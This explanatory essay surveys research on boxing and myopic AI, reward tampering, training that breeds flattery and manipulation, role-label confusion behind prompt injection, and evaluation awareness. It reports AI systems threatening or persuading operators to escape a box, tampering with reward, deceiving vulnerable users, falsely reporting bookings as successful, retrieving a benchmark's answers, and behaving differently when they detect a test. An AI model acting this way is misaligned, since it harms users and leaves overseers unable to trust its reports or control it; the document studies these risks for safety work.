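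The system's designers respond to the objection that nobody can run it by saying that it often helps to solve a problem in theory first. They say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and go, was inconceivable before minimax, the basic theory of how to choose moves in such games. The analogy supports the claim that an impractical theory can be useful, but it doesn't show that a practical approximation would keep the system's indifference, which depends on exact features of the prior.

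The room might also leak in ways that nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box for the operator, surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete and by a cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. If air enters the vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole installation. The computer sits in a wall where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the machine to alter the memory cell by hand during an episode.

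The case for this room depends on physical assumptions, including a complete list of the ways information can travel. In an online discussion, one reader objected that people can prove something impossible only under their current model of physics, and a superintelligence might understand physics better. One of the designers replied that a person or an isolated computer with limited energy is very unlikely to be able to use an unknown channel. The reader also pointed out that the room doesn't need to be perfect if the system has no wish to get out.

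Another worry is what the system does before it becomes indifferent. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, especially since the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal.

The system has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this problem by trial and error, because a deceptive answer is not part of a plan to gain power. For example, the operators could ask for a proposal in one episode and, in the next, for the best argument that it will fail.

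Blackmail is more serious. The system could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. The designers reply that the system can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This works if operators recognise that they are carrying out the threat, but the designers say that an operator might act for the system unknowingly. An operator who leaves with a false belief may also do harm that the system never planned. The theorem would therefore remove one motive for harmful influence, but conversations with the system could still cause harm.

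### Why an advanced agent might test its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the ambiguity also arises outside boxes. If people send an agent a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every observation about the goal reaches the agent as a message.

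In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could believe that its reward is the number on the box (the distal model) or the number the camera reads (the proximal model). It could test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would reject the distal model.

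The magic box is always right, so the failure doesn't come from measuring the wrong thing. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that a more careful specification would prevent it.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and recognises when information is worth paying for.
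3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents where winning is possible.

If all six hold, Cohen expects the agent to take control of the world and use its resources to protect the number in the camera's view. A small, visible act of tampering would lead people to switch it off. Even with its reward at the maximum, the agent could make that reward slightly more secure, for example by guarding against comets. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

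The second and fourth assumptions depend heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the program in the box earns 0.7 per step by working normally, and gives "stored" a probability of 0.1. If it tampers with the cell, it gets 1 at every step if "stored" is true. If "given" is true, it gets 0 for one step and then returns to work. Over N steps, the expected gain from trying this is

0.1 × N + 0.9 × 0.7 × (N − 1) − 0.7 × N = 0.03N − 0.63

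The test is worth making only if more than 21 steps remain. With 1,000 steps left it gains about 29 points of reward, and with five steps left it loses about half a point. (These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the possibility that someone shuts the program down.)

Cohen says a short enough horizon makes the fourth assumption fail, and a sealed room like the one in Boxed Myopic AI would probably make the fifth fail. But a time limit depends on the clock that measures it. If an agent is supposed to care only about the next hour but could keep the clock from reaching the end of that hour, designers have to ask how long it would take the agent to do so.

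The third assumption fails for a chess program because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a model of a computer on Earth that runs a chess game and records the winner. An agent that already has to model computers and cameras for its work needs little more to represent the proximal model. The program in the box is somewhere between the two, depending on how much it learns about machines from its tasks.

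One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit if it included the exception "unless the button is pressed", which would make it a little more complex. He thought it worth investigating whether designers could make the model so complex that the agent would ignore it.

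### Designs that respond to the ambiguity

An agent might also decline to run the experiment. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible world model predicts. In the example above, normal work earns 0.7 under both models, while tampering earns 1 under "stored" and 0 under "given". The pessimistic agent compares 0.7 with 0 and keeps working. This works only if the agent keeps "given" among its plausible models, and Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled whether it would.

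*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. A 1 typed by the operator is evidence that a message was good, but a 1 shouldn't count as evidence if the program put it in the cell itself. Everitt and Hutter add a constraint, based on the agent's own beliefs, that removes the incentive to tamper without requiring a list of forbidden actions.

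*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the rule that computes reward from changing the information that the rule receives. For the program in the box, this is the difference between rewriting the grader and altering the answer that the grader reads. The paper gives design principles that together stop either kind of tampering from helping the agent achieve its goals.

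Short horizons are also closer to practical use than before. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, discusses a training method that optimises each action against a person's judgement of whether it is generally good. The person can consider long-term consequences, but the training doesn't reward the system for carrying out a plan over many steps. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Because it relies on the person's judgement, it doesn't rule out convincing but wrong answers.

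### Whether trained systems want reward at all

These arguments assume a system that tries to get reward. The researcher Alex Turner disputes this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to reach a pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reward shapes a system's internals during training, but that the trained system won't primarily value reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* calls these claims true and important, but proposes a narrower version.

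Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that much of the disagreement is about words. "Believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "just wants to win at chess" describe the same behaviour in an agent. The more important question is whether the agent has to learn its goal as it goes along. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. In an online comment, Cohen claims more generally that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of which events lead to reinforcement, or else fail at certain tasks.

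The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training process with a good model of the world could simulate such situations in advance and correct a system's behaviour in them. This is a reason to expect advanced training to make systems pursue reward more closely than humans pursue reproductive success, but it is a prediction about future methods.

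The two positions partly concern different systems. In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system towards actions that scored well and don't plan with a learned model of the environment. Cohen's argument concerns agents that reason about where their reward comes from. A program produced by training on past scores might hold neither the "given" nor the "stored" hypothesis about reward. It would then have no reason to tamper with the cell, though it could still influence the operator, as the program that learned to say thank you did.

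## Influencing operators without a concept of a person

A program can learn to send messages that earn more reward without having any hypothesis about where the reward comes from, because training tends to reinforce any feature of a message that raises the score. The effect on the program is the same whether the score rises because of a gap in the grader's code, a faulty memory cell or the operator's vanity.

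The program can influence its operator by selection or by planning. In selection, it sends a message because similar messages scored well in the past, and they scored well because of their effect on the operator. In planning, it predicts how a message will affect the operator and chooses it for that effect. Only planning requires a model of how the operator will respond.

### How a habit spreads

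Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for an idealised kind of training, which raises reward as far as it can while keeping the system close to its original behaviour. Suppose that a share p of the system's original replies to some prompt have a certain feature. Training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m_1 − m_0) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. The average of e^(βr) is m_1 over replies with the feature, m_0 over replies without it, and Z over all replies.

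Suppose the program in the box thanks its operator in 20% of its messages. Those messages score 0.6 and all others score 0.5. With β at 5, training raises the share of thank-yous to 29%. With β at 20 it reaches 65%, and with β at 50 it reaches 97%.

The formula contains only frequencies and rewards, so if a fault added 0.1 to the score of every message containing the word "river", and a fifth of messages contained it, "river" would spread exactly as fast as "thank you". Selection can't spread a phrase that never appears, because if p is zero, the change is zero, however high the reward would have been.

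### Two circuits that used their surroundings

Engineers have seen selection produce systems that exploit unplanned features of their surroundings, even when those systems are far too simple to have a concept of anything. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used 100 logic cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip, and a string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and its connections to its neighbours. The circuit had no clock or external timing components. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasted at least tens of thousands of times longer.

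The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with some recombination and an average of 2.7 random changes each. Each trial took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks.

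Nothing in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these could not affect the output through any wired path, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them constant. They may have acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

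A later experiment used things outside the device. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The search could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of programmable switches, but it had no capacitors, which usually set the timing. Random arrangements almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

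Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough to score well during the two milliseconds of sampling.

Many of the non-oscillating circuits also responded to people. When someone brought a hand close, the output voltage rose and stayed high while they remained there. If the person was earthed, the voltage fell. A human body affected the circuit as an electrical disturbance, and nothing in the circuit could identify that disturbance as a person.

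Other circuits relied on the laboratory in ways nobody noticed until something changed. Some circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These results don't imply that a program on an ordinary computer would discover radio. Bird and Layzell argue that a device can build a new sensor only if it is physical, its components have no fixed roles, and those components respond to many kinds of influence. They also argue that a simulation can't produce a new sensor, because its programmer must specify in advance how its parts can affect each other. Engineers design digital computers so that stray voltages don't change the results.

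But a human operator meets all three conditions. Nobody can list in advance everything about a message that might change the score a person types. Even if everything else in the box were simulated, adding an operator would bring back the kind of unplanned influence that the simulation excluded.

### Training on approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case involving people. After an update, GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

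The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show why such a problem is easy to miss, since users' approval was part of both the training and the evidence for release.

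A test at Meta came closer to isolating the cause. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
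|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have received one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, and said it repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. A system that understood why people send hearts would have had little reason to do this.

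It is less clear whom or what the goodbyes exploited. The training used a second model's predictions of people's reactions as its reward, not the live reactions themselves, so the goodbyes may have raised the prediction without pleasing anyone. The chatbot's more cheerful tone probably contributed more to the increase in real hearts. The same training therefore seems to have produced one habit that worked on people and another that worked mainly on the model predicting their reactions.

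### Different treatment for different users

Selection can also produce a system that treats some people differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do. Only 2% of these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. The model learned to encourage those users and to respond appropriately to the rest. It did so even when the descriptions of the vulnerable users did not say they were gullible, so other cues in the descriptions were enough.

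An example with invented numbers shows why even 2% is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 40% to 90%, but lowers everyone else's from 70% to 10%. Encouraging nobody earns approval 69.4% of the time, and encouraging everybody earns it 11.6% of the time. Encouraging only the vulnerable users does best, at 70.4%, but the gain is just one percentage point, so it would barely show in an average over all users.

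Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another task, where the booking tool always failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lying, but the first model began steering users away from booking at all.

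Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it and can learn only what works on annotators in general. A box with a single long-term operator lacks this protection, because an AI that learns what works on average there has learned what works on that person.

These language models had learned from human writing, so they already had some concept of a person. When Williams and colleagues had one of their models write out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating a user for the user's own good, although such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Selection produced circuits that exploited their surroundings without any concepts, and approval changed how the language models behaved towards people. No experiment here combines the two, so the claim that a system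 with no concept of a person could learn to flatter rests partly on the general formula.

### What newer work has found

Human approval can push a system towards or away from flattery, depending on the question. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models, which predict human preferences, gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

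Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weak overall preference for agreement in three collections of human judgements. In the collection with the strongest preference, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, which means much of it was not a preference for flattery.

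They also produced flattery without a human scorer. A language model wrote scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another small model trained on scores based on those rules. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rules favoured the value, and in 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, this means an automatic grader in the running example could train the program to flatter its operator even if the operator never scored it.

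### Selection beyond the system's own horizon

A system trained only for its next reward can still come to influence people over longer periods if somebody selects among whole systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward now but raises it in the next round. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training algorithms, learners usually didn't. They then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies from the best 20%. Learners could then come to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its current reward.

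Developers might add such a loop without noticing. If they run ten copies of the boxed program for a month, each with its own operator, and keep the copy with the highest total score, they may be choosing the one that put its operator in a generous mood. Even Boxed Myopic AI, which plans only to the end of an episode, could face this pressure if developers chose among versions by their results over many episodes.

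Krueger and colleagues suggest moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from changes it made. For a boxed AI, this would mean constantly rotating its operators. The method worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

### Where selection runs out

Selection needs many trials and a score that rewards partial success. Thompson's first attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it. Bird and Layzell's search could not find an oscillator until they rewarded noise.

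A program gets much less feedback from trying to persuade a gatekeeper to open the box. Suppose persuasion takes a particular sequence of ten messages, and the program produces each one by chance one time in 20. If only the complete sequence earns a score, the program needs about 20^10 attempts on average, or ten trillion. If each correct message earns something and training preserves it, about 200 attempts are enough. A real gatekeeper would probably also become suspicious after a few failures, and a program that succeeded might never return to training, where its success could be reinforced.

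A planner can run the trials inside its model instead of on real operators. If its model includes the facts that people under pressure take shortcuts and that this gatekeeper has a deadline tomorrow, it can combine them in a message that nobody has ever scored. The planner needs a model that predicts how this gatekeeper will react, but it doesn't have to classify the gatekeeper as a person.

The limit on selection is only partial, because some habits transfer to new settings. When Thompson moved the final population to a new part of the chip, one circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score without further evolution. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the result would work on any chip of that type. Similarly, a program trained on thousands of operators might use appeals that work on most strangers at the first attempt. Williams and colleagues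 found that harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others.

After long training, a program could also plan how to influence its operator instead of only repeating behavior that training selected. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a program trained to win approval over long conversations might develop a model of its operator.

### Which boxing arguments survive

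The broad argument from ignorance fails even if the program never separates its operator from its hardware, because selection can still make its messages influence the operator. The argument does hold in a narrower form, since such a program is unlikely to talk a new gatekeeper into a single, unprecedented act of release if nothing in its training resembled that task. Operators can undermine this condition by granting small favours, such as longer sessions or more memory, and scoring the messages that obtained them, because each favour could then provide the partial success that selection needs.

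The opposing argument, that an AI will deliberately persuade its gatekeeper, doesn't apply to this program without the added premise that the program has a model of how gatekeepers respond. That model could treat gatekeepers as complicated machines.

Arguments based on cutting off feedback don't depend on what the program represents. If nothing that happens outside the box can affect the program's scores or the choice of which version to keep, selection won't favour versions for causing outside events. The program could still cause them by accident, for instance if its flattering messages led an operator to trust it and act on bad advice. Inspecting the program for a concept of its operator would not reveal this danger, because a program can flatter without one.

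## What language models know about who is on the other side

A language model, unlike the program in the running example, has a concept of a person before it meets an operator, because the human writing it learned from is full of people, computers, examinations and AI laboratories. If it took the program's place in the box, it would already have the hypothesis that somebody is typing and would only need to work out which source had produced a particular message.

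This makes part of the inference much faster. In the earlier example, each useful reply multiplied the odds of a goal-directed source by 2.8, so a program with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needed seven replies to pass even odds. A model that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 74% after one reply and 98% after four.

But a language model can consider a possibility that the blank program could not: another language model may be answering. This stand-in counts as hardware because no person chooses its replies, but it behaves like an agent. It would pick the useful reply about as often as a human operator would, so useful replies barely help the model tell the two apart. The model has to look for other evidence, such as the labels and writing style of the messages it receives, and how the other side reacts to questions.

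### Labels in the stream

In the running example, a reply had no field for the sender. Language models that hold conversations do get something similar. The software around the model inserts markers that divide the text into messages and give each message a role. A system message usually carries the developer's instructions, a user message comes from whoever is using the model, and a tool message contains the output of a program such as a search engine. The model's own earlier messages have the assistant role. The model still receives the markers and messages as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*), where a token is a short piece of text.

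The labels record which channel a message came through, but people and programs can use the same channels. A script can send user messages, and a tool can return an email that a person wrote. Even a model that followed the labels perfectly would still have to guess whether a message came from a person.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested what the labels do inside a model. They took 150 neutral descriptions and presented each one as an assistant, user or system message, so that only the label and its formatting changed. They then compared the model's internal activity on the three versions:

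R = distance between the user and system versions ÷ average distance from the assistant version to the other two

If R is 1, the three roles are about equally far apart in the model. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, R is 0.98 for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" as they enter the network. After the first of its 64 layers, R for the message itself is 0.26, so the user and system versions are about a quarter as far from each other as they are from the assistant version.

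Thirteen of the 25 models in the study set their own messages apart in this way. Only seven could also recognise those messages when asked who had written them. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% under the assistant label and at most 7% under the others. Because the same text appeared under every label, it could only have been going by the label. All seven models that passed were among the 13 with the internal mark. If the mark and the recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be

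C(13, 7) ÷ C(25, 7) ≈ 0.004

Li and colleagues also changed the mark directly. Along a few directions in each layer, they replaced the internal values of a model's own message with those the user version would have had. The rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every model they edited. The reverse edit made each of those models claim some of the user's messages.

The mark can also affect behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model was supposed to invite the user to guess if the message was labelled as the assistant's, and to guess the number itself if the message was labelled as the user's. Some models could not play the game. In the rest, editing the mark either moved the model towards the other role or had no effect.

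These models therefore distinguish their own messages from everyone else's much more clearly than they distinguish other sources from one another. Switching a text from the user label to the system label changed a typical model's predictions only one to three times as much as changing one ordinary word in the preceding sentence. A model could therefore class an operator's message and a message from other software alike, as text it did not write. However, Li and colleagues did not test tool messages, and they deliberately used texts without any style that might have revealed the source.

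Even the mark that separates the model's own messages from other text depends on small details of formatting. The software around Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%, although the model still recognised 63% of its messages if it could reason first. Two earlier models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, have no such mark. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark forms when developers train a model to act over many steps, because the model has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads. They have not yet compared versions from before and after such training.

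### When style and label disagree

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a message's role from a model's internal activity. The training texts were identical under every role label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When the model read text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text.

The distinction between user and tool is the closest these systems have to the distinction between operator and hardware, and here writing style had more influence than the label. The two studies are compatible. The open model gpt-oss-20b appears in both, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues it correctly identified 77% of the messages labelled as its own. Models seem to rely on the label unless the writing style contradicts it.

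A model could come to rely on style to tell who is speaking because, as Ye and colleagues point out, labels and style always go together in ordinary conversations, so training gives it little reason to separate them. Style also shows in every sentence of a long message, while the label appears once at the start. Such a model can recognise an operator it has not encountered before, but it can also mistake a machine for an operator if the machine writes like one.

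### Telling one model from another

In a Turing test, a human judge talks to a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with language models. The judge's partner is equally likely to be a second copy of the judge or a different model imitating it, and the judge can ask any questions before deciding which it is. Nine models played 2,160 games in all combinations.

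Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with 81% of its verdicts correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77% of the time, GPT-5.4 55%, and Mistral Large 45%, which is slightly worse than guessing. If a judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a verdict from Gemini multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3, and one from GPT-5.4 by only 1.2. But GPT-5.4 was the best impostor and fooled the other models in 91% of its games, so a model can imitate a source well and still be bad at recognising one.

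Longer conversations helped the good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate as the judge was 40% after one exchange and 90% after three or more. Extra exchanges did not help a weak judge. One would expect this if a conversation can reveal the evidence, but only when the judge asks the right questions. The impostors could improve too. After Gemini had a short conversation with a real Claude, its imitation became almost impossible for Claude to detect.

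The judges relied heavily on style and self-description. In 88.5% of the games whose questions the researchers could classify, the judge asked about things like identity, formatting or policies, and in 62.6% it asked about mathematics, science, code or facts. But most results changed little when the instructions prohibited questions about identity and style, so style was not the whole explanation.

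In one game, Claude asked its partner, Gemini, whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual, and Gemini admitted that it was. Claude found the admission impressively reflective but slightly suspicious, and wrongly decided that its partner was another Claude. Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice face the same problem, since each has to interpret behaviour that the other may have chosen knowing it would be interpreted.

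Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe a case in which style doesn't matter. If every copy of a model has a password in its configuration, the judge can ask for it, and an impostor that has never met a real copy will fail. An operator and a boxed model could share a secret in the same way. The model would then know that its partner had the password, but not whether a person had typed it.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models could often identify which family of models they were talking to, most reliably when it was their own. Models that knew who they were dealing with adjusted to a collaborator's abilities and tailored their work to the model judging it. If a boxed model could identify its automatic grader, it could adapt to that grader just as it could to a person.

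### Telling people from machines

Unlike the judges in those games, which had to recognise copies of themselves, a boxed model would have to recognise a human. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested whether three models could tell if short texts about computing came from a person or an AI. The human texts were 25 passages from textbooks, research papers and teaching materials written before 2020. The same three models wrote the AI texts, each producing 25 in its ordinary style and 25 meant to pass as human. The table shows how often each judge was right.

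| Source of the text | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12% | 72% | 68% |
| AI, ordinary style | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4, writing to pass as human | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude, writing to pass as human | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini, writing to pass as human | 0% | 16% | 4% |

GPT-4's high scores on ordinary AI text are weak evidence that it can tell AI text from human text, because it also called 22 of the 25 human texts AI. Claude's verdicts were more informative. It answered "human" for 72% of the human texts and 4% of the ordinary AI texts, so a "human" verdict from Claude multiplies the odds of a human author by 18.

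The advantage disappears when the machine's text is disguised as human writing. Claude labeled 84% of Gemini's disguised texts as human, compared with 72% of the texts people had written. The answer "human" would then be slight evidence that the author was a machine. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Burger and colleagues collected the judgements by hand in May and June 2025, with one attempt per text, and much stronger models have appeared since. Their test was also hard because textbook prose is formal, which is one of the things that make a text look machine-written, while the disguised texts were chatty. An operator typing quickly into a terminal would probably be easier to recognise as human.

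A boxed model can also ask questions, which the judges of these texts could not do. The games between models suggest that this helps a good judge considerably. But neither study tested whether a model could recognize a live person by talking to them. In ordinary use, a model that assumed every user message came from a person would often be right without detecting anything.

### Saying that it is a test

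Many tests of AI systems run automatically, so only hardware answers the model during the test, but people designed the test and will probably read the results. The model could correctly conclude that nobody is typing the replies, but that someone will look at the results later. The second conclusion may matter more if the model's plan depends on people watching the model or releasing it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. People use the term when they have evidence for any of three separate claims: that a model says it is being tested, that it can detect tests, and that it behaves differently when it detects one.

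A model's statements are the easiest evidence to count, because researchers can search its reasoning and replies for remarks about tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this for its system cards, its published reports on a model's abilities and safety. The Claude Sonnet 5 card describes the rate of such remarks as "significantly higher than in prior models".

A model can remark on being tested more often without getting better at detecting tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model made such remarks about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

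### Detecting a test

To show that a model can detect tests, a researcher has to compare its answers on tests with its answers in ordinary use. A model that called every conversation a test would never miss one, but its answers wouldn't distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Some cases are convincing without that comparison. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised which published test it was taking and obtained the answers. A habit of remarking on tests could not have produced this, because the model had to identify the right test.

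Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, studied a weaker kind of evidence. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs. In each pair, one paragraph was in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary, long sentences and citations, and the other was in the style of an ordinary user. They attached the paragraphs to programming questions and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or helping a real user.

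Even when the system message told them they were deployed, the models answered "evaluation" 15–55% of the time. Writing in the researcher's style raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points in every model and under every system message. As with user and tool text, how a message was written affected the models' judgement even when they were told explicitly where it came from.

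The gap of 13 to 27 points measures how strongly the models associate a certain way of writing with researchers. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the paragraphs in both styles were part of a test and "evaluation" was the right answer for all of them. An operator who writes plainly would give less away, and the models might mistake an ordinary user who cites papers for an examiner.

For three models, Baek and colleagues compared versions that reason before answering with versions that don't. The reasoning versions answered "evaluation" more often, by about 9 to 31 points, and mentioned details such as an unusually well-structured specification. The other versions tended to dismiss the same details as things a real user might write.

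A model can also be told that its surroundings are simulated when they are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it was in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Acting on it

The hardest of the three claims to establish is that recognising a test changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to measure this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts,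 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a trap, or go along with one because it thinks nothing is at stake, and both would count. Anthropic's written principles for Claude allow it to suspect a test but ask it to behave the same way regardless. The 43% can't show how far the model departs from that.

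In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and tested the effect of adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so this result and the 43% figure apply to the same model.

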